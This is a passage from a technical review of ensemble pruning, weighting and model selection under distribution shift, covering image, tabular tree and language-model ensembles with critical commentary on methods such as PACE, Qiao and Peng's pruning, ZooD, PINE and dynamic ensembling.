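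After each step, PACE also searches for an input on which the new and original ensembles disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list of inputs whose predictions it must preserve and solves the problem again. If it proves that no such input exists, the two ensembles always predict the same class. Akkerman and colleagues report that PACE produces smaller ensembles than earlier pruning and compression methods.

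A guarantee that a pruned ensemble predicts the same labels as the original can still hold under distribution shift, because it concerns individual inputs rather than average accuracy on the source data. If the guarantee covers every possible input, the pruned ensemble has the same accuracy as the original on any target distribution and makes the same mistakes, though its confidence may differ.

But covering every input limits how much PACE can prune, so it lets users exclude from its guarantee inputs on which the original vote was close or that look unlike the training data. Akkerman and colleagues argue that preserving predictions on out-of-distribution inputs has little practical value. Under distribution shift, however, those may be the inputs that the ensemble has to classify, and the guarantee would no longer cover them.

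## Pruning image models for unseen domains

When an image classifier is deployed in a new place, unlabelled images from that place are usually available long before labelled ones. Qiao and Peng (2024), in *Ensemble Pruning for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, use these unlabelled images to decide which models to keep. They look for models that work differently from one another on the target domain, and use source labels only to count errors.

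The detailed results cover two of the DomainBed datasets. Terra Incognita has 24,788 photographs of wild animals in ten classes, taken by camera traps at four locations. VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes from four older collections. Each location or collection serves in turn as the target, and the models train on the other three.

### Greedy selection on DomainBed

The usual way to prune on DomainBed is greedy selection on source validation data. Ramé and colleagues compared it with keeping every network when they introduced DiWA, which averages the weights of separately fine-tuned networks. The table shows how much greedy selection changed target accuracy, in percentage points, with pools of 20 networks.

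| Dataset | Classification layer starts at random | Classification layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| VLCS | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Office-Home | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Terra Incognita | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| DomainNet | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Mean | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Greedy selection produced only one large gain, from 48.9% to 50.5% on Terra Incognita, by filtering some bad runs out of the pool. Training the classification layer first raised the uniform average to 51.4% and left little for greedy selection to fix. On PACS and Office-Home, greedy selection probably discarded networks that were useful on the target domain.

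The data used to select networks can matter more than the selection algorithm. On ColoredMNIST, where colour is a misleading cue in the target domain, greedy selection gave 10.0% target accuracy when it used source data and 21.5% when it used target labels. The best single network chosen with target labels also reached 21.5%.

### Selection with unlabelled target images

Qiao and Peng start with $N$ trained models and keep $K$ of them.

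1. Run every model on $n$ held-out source images. Let $G_{ii}$ be the number of images that model $i$ gets wrong and $G_{ij}$ the number that models $i$ and $j$ both get wrong. Rescale these counts to
$$\tilde G_{ii}=\frac{G_{ii}}{n},\qquad \tilde G_{ij}=\frac12\left(\frac{G_{ij}}{G_{ii}}+\frac{G_{ij}}{G_{jj}}\right),$$
which are the model's error rate and the average share of the two models' errors that they have in common.
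2. Run every model on a sample of target images and estimate its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive its predictions are to each of its parameters. The calculation draws labels from the model's own predictions, so it needs no true ones. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two models' Fisher information, their similarity is $W_{ij}=\exp(-D_{ij}^2/2)$. A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14.
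3. Let $z_i$ be 1 for a model that stays and 0 for one that goes, and choose the $K$ models that minimise
$$z^{\top}\tilde G z+\lambda\,z^{\top}Wz.$$
The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of similarity on the target relative to errors on the source.
4. Instead of checking every subset, allow values of $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and solve the resulting semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard software can handle. Then keep the $K$ models with the largest values.

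The main experiments keep ten of 20 models and set $\lambda$ to 1. In one solution for Terra Incognita, eight models had a value of 1, eight had a value of almost 0, and four were in between, so rounding decided only which two of those four to keep. An exhaustive search of all 184,756 subsets of ten scored 52.1% on Terra Incognita and 80.0% on VLCS, compared with 52.1% and 79.9% for the relaxation, so any weakness in the method comes from the objective rather than the relaxation.

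The first term of that objective gives accuracy less weight than it may seem to. When $K$ is ten, it adds up ten error rates and ninety overlaps. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of source images wrong and share 80% of their errors. Model C gets 30% wrong, and the errors it shares with A make up 60% of A's errors and 20% of its own, for an average overlap of 0.4. The term is 0.1 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8 for A and B, but 0.1 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 for A and C. Lower values are better, so A and C score better even though C is much less accurate than B, and the second term then rewards dissimilarity again.

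Comparing sensitivities parameter by parameter also requires networks with the same architecture. The experiments used only pools of ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they don't support Qiao and Peng's claim that the method is suitable for any pretrained models.

### Results with DiWA models

The table gives target accuracy when the models to be combined come from DiWA. The ± figures are spreads over three trials.

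| Target | Uniform | Greedy | Qiao and Peng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 100 | 55.3 ± 2.0% | 54.4 ± 1.3% | 57.0 ± 1.6% |
| Location 38 | 45.3 ± 0.2% | 46.0 ± 0.3% | 46.7 ± 0.2% |
| Location 43 | 62.0 ± 0.4% | 60.1 ± 0.3% | 60.7 ± 0.7% |
| Location 46 | 42.7 ± 0.3% | 41.0 ± 0.5% | 43.9 ± 0.5% |
| Terra Incognita, mean | 51.3% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| Caltech101 | 98.7 ± 0.2% | 98.9 ± 0.1% | 99.0 ± 0.1% |
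| LabelMe | 64.1 ± 0.3% | 64.5 ± 0.2% | 64.6 ± 0.3% |
| SUN09 | 75.5 ± 0.1% | 72.8 ± 0.1% | 76.5 ± 0.3% |
| VOC2007 | 79.1 ± 0.2% | 80.6 ± 0.5% | 79.6 ± 0.2% |
| VLCS, mean | 79.3% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Pruning with target images beat the uniform average on seven of the eight targets with half as many models, but the differences are small. If the spreads are standard errors, as is customary on DomainBed, only the gains at location 38 and on SUN09 would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. Comparing the methods trial by trial on the same pools might detect more. Qiao and Peng also pruned two other kinds of pool, described below. Across all three kinds, their method beat the uniform average in 19 of 24 comparisons, but in seven of those 19 the gain was no larger than the bigger of the two spreads.

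Differences between studies are at least as large. Greedy selection scored 0.9 points below uniform on Terra Incognita here, but 0.2 to 1.6 points above it in Ramé and colleagues' experiments, which used nearly the same recipe. A gain of 0.8 points in one study could easily depend on the particular pool of models.

Five older pruning methods, which use only source data, did no better than greedy selection overall. They scored between 49.8% and 51.5% on Terra Incognita and between 78.0% and 79.2% on VLCS. Only the pairwise objective of Bian and colleagues beat the uniform average on Terra Incognita, by 0.2 points, and no method beat it on VLCS. Qiao and Peng conclude that diversity on source data does not carry over to the target domain.

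One of the five minimises only the first term of Qiao and Peng's objective, using the same kind of relaxation, so comparing it with their method is nearly a controlled test of the target images' value. It scored 50.9% and 79.2%, and adding the similarity term raised these scores by 1.2 and 0.7 points. This gain is better evidence for the new term than the comparison with the uniform average. It also shows that the rival methods were at a disadvantage, because none of them saw any target images.

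The experiments lack two of the most important comparisons, one with the average or best accuracy of the individual models in each pool and one with a larger single network. The single-model baseline, at 46.1% on Terra Incognita and 77.5% on VLCS, comes from an earlier study with a different training set-up.

### Where pruning lowered accuracy

Of the other two pools, one was a standard deep ensemble, whose predictions Qiao and Peng averaged. The other came from *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), whose networks should be more varied than DiWA's because each starts from a network fine-tuned on a different auxiliary task.

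The table shows how many points pruning added to the uniform combination's accuracy on Terra Incognita.

| Target | Deep ensemble | DiWA | Model Ratatouille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 100 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Location 38 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| Location 43 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Location 46 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Mean | +1.1 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

With Model Ratatouille, pruning scored 51.7% on average, the uniform combination 51.8%, and greedy selection only 49.2%. More varied networks may be less redundant, leaving less to prune. But on VLCS, pruning the Ratatouille models raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.4%, about as much as it did for the other pools.

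The uniform and greedy figures for Model Ratatouille at each location are identical to those its inventors had published. If Qiao and Peng copied these figures and trained new models for their own method, they compared the methods on different pools of models, and a one-point gap at one location is little evidence that either method is better.

Pruning lowered the accuracy of all three pools at location 43. When Qiao and Peng varied the number of models they kept, accuracy at the other three locations rose and then fell, but at location 43 it was highest with all 20. They take location 43's accuracy, the highest of the four, as a sign of a smaller shift, and infer that pruning helps more when the shift is larger.

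This inference depends heavily on a single location. High accuracy there may only mean that the animals are easier to recognise. Caltech101 is far easier, with nearly 99% accuracy, yet pruning the DiWA models did no harm on it. Among the three locations where pruning helped those models, the gain was largest at the easiest (1.7 points at location 100) and smallest at the hardest (1.2 points at location 46).

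A second experiment by Qiao and Peng is also evidence against their interpretation. They trained DiWA models on location 43 alone and tested them on the others. With only one training location, the uniform average's accuracy fell by 17 points at location 100 and by 10 at location 38, so the shift was presumably larger. The gain from pruning also fell, from 1.7 and 1.4 points respectively to 0.7 at both locations. On VLCS, training on one collection instead of three made little difference to the gain.

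Theory also gives no general reason to expect pruning to help more under larger shifts. If members are equally good and differ only by chance, dropping half of them does more harm under a shift that raises variance. Pruning can help more only if the shift also makes the members more unequal in quality or makes some of them more redundant than others. This may well happen on some targets, but accuracy alone is not enough to identify them.

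### A dissimilar subset may not be accurate

Qiao and Peng support their method with a lemma that the models it keeps are on average no more similar to one another than the models in the whole pool. They prove this by comparing the most dissimilar subset with a random subset of the same size. The random subset has the same expected similarity as the pool, so the most dissimilar subset cannot be more similar than the pool.

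However, the proof applies only to minimising similarity, whereas the method also counts source errors. Suppose the method must keep two of three models, A, B and C, which have equal error rates. A and B share 10% of their errors, and C shares 50% of its errors with each of them. The similarity on target images is 0.9 between A and B and 0.6 for the other two pairs. The sum of overlap and similarity is 1.0 for A and B and 1.1 for the other pairs, so the method keeps A and B. Their similarity of 0.9 is above the pool's average of 0.7, so the lemma fails for the objective that the method minimises.

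Even where it holds, the lemma does not address accuracy. The similarity term could be very useful in the earlier example, where two members share a failed shortcut and a third avoids it. If it scored the first two as similar, pruning would keep the third and one of the others, giving a target error of 1.25, compared with 3 after pruning on source data.

Suppose instead that the unusual member is bad on the target. The two similar members each have a squared error of 1 on the target, with a cross term of 0.9, and the third has a squared error of 9, with cross terms of 0.5. Keeping the similar pair gives an error of 0.95, while keeping the third member and one of the others gives 2.75. The similarities could be the same as before, so a method that uses only similarities can't distinguish the two cases.

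Qiao and Peng recognise this danger and rely on source accuracy to keep bad models out, citing other studies that found a strong correlation between source and target accuracy ("accuracy on the line"). On VLCS, the similarity and source-error terms both helped, but on Terra Incognita, giving similarity more weight and source errors less raised target accuracy. They suspect that source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy when the shift is large. If so, the safeguard is weakest under the shifts for which they recommend the method.

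They also adapt the decomposition of Wood and colleagues, but it defines diversity as the spread of the members' predictions, not as a difference in Fisher information. Two networks can make identical predictions with different parameters. The theorem also applies to combined predictions, whereas the best results on both datasets come from averaging weights.

The two figures in the paper that seem to show the missing link to accuracy both use target labels. One shows that removing a particular model from a set of ten DiWA models can raise target accuracy. With ten removals to try, at least one would probably help by chance even if all the models were equally useful. The figure shows that a better subset exists, but it doesn't show that the subset can be found without labels.

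The other figure plots accuracy against diversity for subsets of ten models at locations 100 and 38. Accuracy rises roughly linearly with diversity, and the subset chosen by the method has higher accuracy and diversity than most of the others. This is useful evidence that the choice is better than random at these two locations, though not at location 43. The upward slope is less informative, because more accurate subsets tend to count as more diverse under the measure used. Qiao and Peng measure diversity as Ramé and colleagues did for DiWA, by the ratio of unshared to shared errors. For two models with independent errors, this ratio is 2 when each is wrong half the time and 3 when each is wrong 40% of the time.

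### Choosing among pretrained models

All the pools so far start from one pretrained ResNet-50. A practitioner can also choose among pretrained models, and that choice may matter much more than which fine-tuned copies to keep. In *ZooD*, Dong, Muhammad and colleagues collected 35 models that differed in architecture, training method and training data, and ranked them for each DomainBed task without using any target images.

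ZooD imitates a new domain by holding out each source domain in turn. It fits a simple linear classifier to a model's features on the remaining source domains, then scores the model by

$$\log p(y'\mid\Phi',y,\Phi)+\log p(\Phi'\mid\Phi),$$

where $\Phi$ and $y$ are the features and labels of the remaining domains, and $\Phi'$ and $y'$ are those of the held-out one. The first part is high when the classifier predicts the held-out labels well. The second is high when the held-out features look like the others, which suggests that the model's features are stable across domains. ZooD averages the scores over the held-out domains and keeps the three best models.

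The ranking took 13 GPU hours across seven datasets, compared with 35,140 for fine-tuning every model. It ordered about 92% of model pairs correctly on Office-Home but only about 70% on Terra Incognita (random guessing would get 50%).

Dong and colleagues then joined the three models' features and trained one linear classifier on them. A further version drops features that seem uninformative.

| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean |
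|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model alone | 96.0% | 79.5% | 84.6% | 37.3% | 48.2% | 69.1% |
| Top three combined | 95.5% | 80.1% | 85.0% | 38.2% | 50.5% | 69.9% |
| Top three, selected features | 96.3% | 80.6% | 85.1% | 42.3% | 50.6% | 71.0% |

Combining ZooD's three top-ranked models raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points over the top-ranked model alone, and lowered it on PACS. Dong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features, and dropping some features helped on every dataset. On PACS, the selected version used only 24% of the features. Redundancy might also explain the small gain, because ZooD scores each model separately and could rank three similar models highest.

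ZooD's top-ranked model alone reached 84.6% on Office-Home, compared with 72.8% for DiWA's average of 60 ResNet-50 networks. This comparison is not a fair test of the methods, because some of ZooD's models were trained on much larger datasets. Still, the 11.8-point gap is far larger than the differences between uniform, greedy and target-based selection, which are mostly a point or two.

Terra Incognita appears to be the exception only because ZooD normally leaves the pretrained features unchanged. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole top-ranked model, that single network reached about 52.6%, beating the previous best result of 50.0% and slightly exceeding the 52.1% from Qiao and Peng's pruned average of ten networks.

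### Weights instead of pruning

No independent replication of Qiao and Peng's results seems to have appeared by late 2026, and newer methods mostly take a different approach. *Structure-informed Risk Minimization for Robust Ensemble Learning* (Qiao, Chen and Peng, 2025), a follow-up, uses neither target images nor pruning. It learns a weight for each model that should work well under the worst of a set of plausible shifts, and uses the relations among the training distributions to determine which shifts are plausible. Qiao and colleagues report better target accuracy than existing ways of combining models.

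Weighting is an alternative to pruning that can reduce a poor model's influence without removing it. Qiao and Peng (2024) argued against using the values of $z_i$ as weights because many were almost zero, but they gave no accuracy for a weighted version. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) learns weights for weak models whose predictions serve as training labels for a stronger one. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) keeps a single saved checkpoint and does no averaging.

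The most recent rival comes from Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, who report beating the 2025 method. They avoid having to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for. The user sets an acceptable loss $\tau$, slightly above the loss on the source, and the method looks for the weights $w$ with the smallest "fragility" $\kappa$ such that

$$R(w,q)\;\le\;\tau+\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{for every } q.$$

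Here $q$ is the mix of classes on the target, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix on the source, $R$ is the ensemble's expected Brier score, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two mixes are. A low fragility means the loss can grow only slowly as the class mix moves away from the source.

The most damaging mix multiplies each class's source share by a factor proportional to $\exp(r_j/\kappa)$, where $r_j$ is the ensemble's loss on that class. Suppose two classes are equally common on the source, with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and $\tau$ is 0.448. The fragility $\kappa$ is then 0.4, and the most damaging mix has 73% of its examples in the harder class. Shifting weight towards models that do well on that class would lower the fragility, even if it slightly raised the loss on the source.

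Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method on text classification, including under changes in the mix of classes and natural shifts between groups or over time. Their theory covers only changes in how common each class is, and assumes examples within a class stay the same. At a new camera location, the animals also appear against different backgrounds and in different light, so neither their theoretical guarantee nor the text results show how well the method would work on Terra Incognita.

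## Tree ensembles and tabular data under shift

Decision trees are the usual ensemble members for tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications. A tree sorts examples through a series of questions about single features and gives every example that reaches the same end point, or leaf, the same prediction. A slightly different training sample can change an early question and therefore everything below it. This gives single trees high variance, which makes them good candidates for averaging.

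### Why trees gain from randomisation

Bagged trees can be very similar despite their different training samples. If one feature predicts the label best, most of the trees will split on it first. A random forest makes this less likely by letting each split choose only from a random subset of the features.

The variance of a very large ensemble is roughly one tree's variance times the correlation between trees. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) describes the lower correlation from random splits as one of the two main explanations for why forests beat bagging. Suppose bagged trees each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so their ensemble has a variance of 0.5. Random splits might raise each tree's variance to 1.2 but lower the correlation to 0.3, giving the forest a variance of 0.36. If a shift tripled the trees' variance and changed nothing else, the forest's advantage over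 bagging would also triple, from 0.14 to 0.42.

The other explanation is regularisation, which means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. *Randomization as Regularization* (Mentch and Zhou, 2019) argues that random splits limit the fit in this way, and attributes the forest's benefits to lower variance alone. If so, forests should beat bagging mainly when the labels are noisy. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) objects that forests would then be popular only in fields with noisy data. Popularity is weak evidence, but the dispute matters under shift because forests that reduce only variance should help under covariate shift but do little to correct an error that all the trees share.

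Some evidence suggests that tree ensembles help under covariate shift. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Bayram and Ahmed in which random forests lost less performance than single models on a wide range of datasets. Those datasets had only two features each, far fewer than most real tables. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, random forests had no effective robustness, because the relationship between their in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy under shift followed the same linear trend as for neural networks.

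### More partitions, more nearby data

Under covariate shift, a tree can fail because it has too little data near the test point. A regression tree divides the input space into cells and predicts the average label of the training points in the test point's cell. If the source data has few examples in that area, the average may depend on one or two noisy labels. A tree with a different random partition has different boundaries around the same test point, so its cell will usually also contain some other training points.

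Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly turn this idea into a measure of how severe a shift is for a given ensemble. Let $X$ be a random test point from the target, $Z_X^m$ the cell that contains it in partition $m$, and $\nu$ the source distribution. Their discrepancy is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\nu\bigl(Z_X^1\cup\dots\cup Z_X^M\bigr)}\right],$$

the expected reciprocal of the share of source data in the combined cells. If one cell covers 0.1% of the source, the reciprocal is 1,000, and a training set of 10,000 would have about ten points there. If the cells of four partitions together cover 0.25%, the reciprocal falls to 400, and the prediction can draw on about 25 points. An extra partition can only enlarge the combined area, so the discrepancy never rises as the ensemble grows.

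That alone doesn't prove that the error falls. The larger area also includes more distant points, whose labels may be less relevant. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's variance bound also multiplies the discrepancy by the number of partitions, a step they acknowledge may be loose for large ensembles.

Their main result therefore concerns how fast the error falls as the training set grows. In their example, target inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, while source inputs have density $(\alpha+1)x^{\alpha}$, so very few fall near 0. The integer $\alpha \ge 2$ sets the severity of the shift. The example uses Mondrian partitions, which in one dimension cut the line at random points, with an average of $\lambda$ cuts per unit length.

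The problem comes from very short cells near 0. The size of the discrepancy there depends on the average of $1/T^{\alpha}$, where $T$ is the furthest that any of the $M$ cells reaches to the right of the test point. One cell reaches less than a small distance $t$ with probability about $\lambda t$, and all $M$ do so with probability about $(\lambda t)^M$, so the average is infinite unless $M$ is greater than $\alpha$. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that the discrepancy is infinite with $\alpha$ or fewer partitions, and that $\alpha+2$ are enough for the error to fall at the best rate any method can guarantee. The table applies their results to a true function with bounded slope.

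| $\alpha$ | Source inputs below 0.1 | Discrepancy infinite | Best rate guaranteed | Data needed to halve the error at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | up to 2 partitions | from 4 | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 0.001% | up to 4 | from 6 | 8 times |
| 6 | 0.00001% | up to 6 | from 8 | 16 times |

In every row, 10% of target inputs are below 0.1. Harsher shifts can therefore need larger ensembles, and even a large enough ensemble learns more slowly under them.

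Earlier work had shown that a single model can reach the same rate by averaging all training points within a fixed distance of the test point. Its window is never too small by chance, so it doesn't need to average over other windows to compensate. The ensemble here corrects a weakness of random partitions, and the result gives no reason to prefer it to a better single model.

The result also doesn't prove that every pruned forest is worse. It covers partitions drawn without looking at the training data, whereas an ordinary forest uses the labels to choose its splits. The estimator also pools training points instead of averaging the trees' predictions. If one cell contains a single point with label 10 and another contains four different points with an average label of 5, the pooled prediction is 6, while averaging the two cells' predictions gives 7.5. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly don't prove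 a lower bound on the error of small ensembles, so an infinite discrepancy means only that their argument gives no useful guarantee. The thresholds are also low. At $\alpha=6$, eight partitions are enough, and a forest pruned from 500 trees to 50 still has far more than that.

### Choosing 100 trees out of 10,000

Merrill's *Ensemble Pruning for OOD Generalization* tests pruning on ordinary decision trees. Qiao and Peng's study, which prunes image models using unlabelled target data, has nearly the same title. The manuscript on Merrill's website has a NeurIPS 2024 footer, but authors can print that footer with the conference's template, so it does not show that the conference accepted the paper.

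The four datasets come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with real shifts. The tasks are to predict voting, diabetes, hypertension and return to hospital within 30 days. For voting, the target data come from different regions than the training data. For diabetes, they come from different racial and ethnic groups; for hypertension, from people with different body mass indexes; and for return to hospital, from patients admitted through the emergency room. For each dataset, Merrill trained 10,000 trees, each on at most 30% of the features and 30% of the training data.

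An evolutionary search similar to GASEN's then looked for the best subset of 100 trees, starting with 200 random subsets and running for 1,000 generations. The ordinary objective is AUC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) on source validation data. The table compares this with other objectives.

| AUC | Voting | Diabetes | Readmission | Hypertension |
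|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: all 10,000 trees | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.675 | 0.686 |
| Source: 100 trees chosen by validation AUC | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.784 | 0.715 |
| Target: all 10,000 trees | 0.876 | 0.807 | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| Target: 100 trees chosen by validation AUC | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Target: 100 trees chosen by Brier score and calibration | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.664 | 0.686 |
| Target: XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.813 | 0.685 | 0.688 |

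Subsets selected by validation AUC scored higher than the whole pool on the source data for all four datasets, but lower on the target data for three of them. Merrill concludes that the selection overfits the source distribution. Much of the problem may instead be overfitting to one validation sample, since the search could try up to 200,000 subsets and the source scores appear to come from the same data it optimised. The voting results support this explanation, because the whole pool did slightly better on the target than on the source, yet the selected subset's AUC fell by 0.07. The shift therefore did not hurt the whole pool. A fresh source test set would have separated the two kinds of overfitting.

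The shift may still have played a part. Each tree can use at most 30% of the features, so on average at least 70% of the trees can't directly use a given shortcut feature. Selection on source data would tend to favour the trees that can, as the rule of Zhou, Wu and Tang can when applied to source errors.

Merrill therefore looked for a better objective among more than 10,000 candidate scores, including measures of accuracy, diversity, calibration and performance on difficult or noisy examples. To compare them, Merrill built 10,000 random subsets of 100 trees and checked which scores ranked the subsets in the same order as their target AUC. On the voting and readmission data, very few subsets beat the whole pool, so Merrill could have found few improvements even with a perfect score.

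By one test, the best score was the variation, across ten clusters of the data, in a loss that gives extra weight to difficult examples. The 25 subsets it ranked highest included an average of three (12%) of the true top 25. A random ranking would include only 0.25% of them, so luck is a poor explanation, even with 10,000 scores to try. But the score had almost no overall correlation with target AUC (0.04), and across the four datasets its top tens included only one of the 40 true top-ten subsets. Merrill also notes that the results behind the 12% average differed considerably between datasets.

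The greater risk is that the chosen scores happen to suit these four datasets. Merrill used target labels from all four to choose the scores, then tested them on the same four. Four datasets are very few for choosing among thousands of scores, however many subsets each one provides. It would have been fairer to choose the scores on three datasets and test them on the fourth. Combining scores did not make target performance much more predictable. The best pair, the Brier score and a cross-entropy adjusted for class balance, explained about 14% of the variance in target AUC.

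The final searches used six pairs of scores on each dataset. They beat selection by validation AUC in 23 of 24 cases, but beat the whole pool in only ten, six of them on the hypertension data. None beat XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble trained on all the training data. Merrill considers that comparison unfair to trees trained on small samples, but a practitioner could use XGBoost instead. The results don't include the performance of the average or best single tree.

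### Preserving predictions inside the source region

*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) preserves the full ensemble's predictions only on inputs that resemble the source data, an option PACE also offers. In a two-feature example with 30 trees, PINE keeps four trees, while an earlier method that preserves all predictions keeps 11.

PINE first fits a simple probability model to the source inputs and scores each input by how unlikely it is under that model. It then uses held-out source inputs to set a cut-off, and inputs scoring at or below it form a region. With 99 held-out inputs, for example, a cut-off at the 90th-lowest score gives a region that should contain at least 90% of new source inputs. Finally, PINE searches for the smallest reweighted set of trees that predicts the same class as the original ensemble everywhere in the region, checking for disagreements as PACE does.

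Yajima and Matsui tested PINE on 12 tabular datasets with boosted ensembles of 30 shallow trees. The method that preserves all predictions removed about 35% of the trees on average. PINE removed 45% when its region covered 95% of source inputs and 68% when it covered only 20%. At 20% coverage, 99.15% of predictions on source test data still stayed the same.

Some inputs that PINE ignores can be impossible. In a dataset on criminal defendants, one such input had both no prior offences and more than three. Ignoring such inputs when simplifying the ensemble does no harm. But an input can also look unlikely because the source data contained few such people, who may become common after a shift.

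Inside the region, the guarantee holds under any shift, as PACE's does, but outside it the pruned ensemble's predictions may differ from the full ensemble's. Under shift, there is no longer a guaranteed limit on how often this can happen, because the 90% figure assumes that new inputs come from the source distribution. If only 40% of target inputs fall inside the region, up to 60% of predictions could change. Yajima and Matsui acknowledge that shift may weaken the guarantee and suggest monitoring and recalibration. Since the score doesn't need labels, one can count how many target inputs fall outside the region, and could send those to the full ensemble.

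Such a check would miss concept shift, under which PINE can faithfully preserve predictions that are now wrong.

The method is also best suited to small ensembles of shallow trees. When Yajima and Matsui increased the tree depth from two to five, the share of trees removed fell from 67% to 34%, and PINE removed almost no trees on six of the 12 datasets. The average running time rose from 4 seconds to over 15 minutes.

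### Different members for different regions

Pruning normally removes a member everywhere, even though it may predict poorly in one part of the target distribution and very well in another. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, studied when it helps to weight members differently by region. Their ensemble combines five regression models: gradient boosting, a random forest, ridge regression, a neural network and nearest neighbours. A regional weight can be zero, so the method can drop a model in one region and keep it in another.

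Diversity alone is not enough for regional weights to help. Suppose model A is exactly right in the north and predicts 2 too high in the south, while model B does the reverse. Their average is 1 too high everywhere, but choosing the right model in each region removes the error completely. Now suppose A is always 1 too high and B is always 1 too low. Their average is already exact, so regional weights add nothing. The models differ by 2 everywhere in both cases, so we can't tell from the size of their disagreement whether regional weights will help.

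Zhou and Lin studied 12 real shifts, such as predicting house prices further north or bicycle rentals in a later year. They used 512 labelled target examples per shift and divided the inputs into eight regions without using the labels. They then compared separate weights for each region with the best single set of weights. Across the shifts, the gain from regional weights had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with the models' disagreement, compared with 0.66 for the severity of the shift.

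Estimating the gain directly worked much better. Zhou and Lin fitted both kinds of weights on part of a labelled sample, compared their errors on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. The estimated gain had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain on separate test data. With four more shifts, the correlation fell to 0.83. For one of these, the popularity of news articles, the estimated gain was close to zero, but regional weights increased the squared error by about seven times the variance of the source labels.

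Zhou and Lin also used artificial errors to isolate what makes regional weights useful. The gain from these weights was practically zero unless the errors differed between regions and some model remained accurate in each one. Making the original models more diverse in general reduced the benefit of regional weights, because it cut the lowest achievable error by 0.058 with a single set of weights but by only 0.022 with regional weights.

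Learning where each model is competent requires target labels, so Qiao and Peng's unlabelled images would not be enough. In the artificial tests, the gain was close to zero with 64 labelled target examples and became substantial only at 256.

Because regional weights can fail badly, Zhou and Lin also built a selection procedure that keeps the single weighted average unless an alternative is clearly better on held-out target labels. The single average is a demanding baseline because it can give one model all the weight, so it should roughly match or beat the best member if there are enough labels to set the weights well. In 48 runs over 16 shifts, the procedure never did worse than this baseline. It kept the single average in 24 runs, chose smoothly varying weights in 12, an overall correction to the models' combined output in 11, and regional weights in one. Unlike pruning and ordinary weighted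 averages, smoothly varying weights and the overall correction can fix an error that all five models share, such as predictions that are too low everywhere.

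## Choosing which language models vote

People who build ensembles of language models usually start with models that are already trained, so they can't train the members to differ. They can only choose which models to ask and how to combine the answers. Developers seldom disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell how far a test question is from it, or whether it included the question. Most studies of voting language models therefore measure accuracy on questions assumed to be new, not under a known shift. These studies give good evidence about redundancy among the members, but only indirect evidence about how ensembles perform under distribution shift.

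### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
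| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because even unrelated models would tend to pick the more plausible wrong options. But agreement on a wrong answer hurts a vote whatever its cause. If two of five models are right, the right answer wins with two votes when the other three each choose a different wrong answer, but loses when all three choose the same one.

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In a regression on the Helm results, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Sharing a developer added only two percentage points on Helm but nearly seven on HuggingFace, where sharing a base architecture added nearly eight. Choosing models from different companies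 doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These figures don't show how often two models fail together. Strong models make fewer errors, so two of them can have a low double-fault rate even if they nearly always agree when both are wrong.

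Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy with a relative of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used in kappa pruning. Chance agreement here is that of two models with the same accuracies but independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions would agree on 64.4% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, they score 0.30. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

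Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, possibly because developers train them on similar instructions. Goel and colleagues doubt that changing the architecture would be enough to restore diversity. In their one small test with instruction-tuned models, however, a transformer had a similarity of about 0.17 to two rival models, while a model with a different architecture from the same developer had a similarity of about 0.06.

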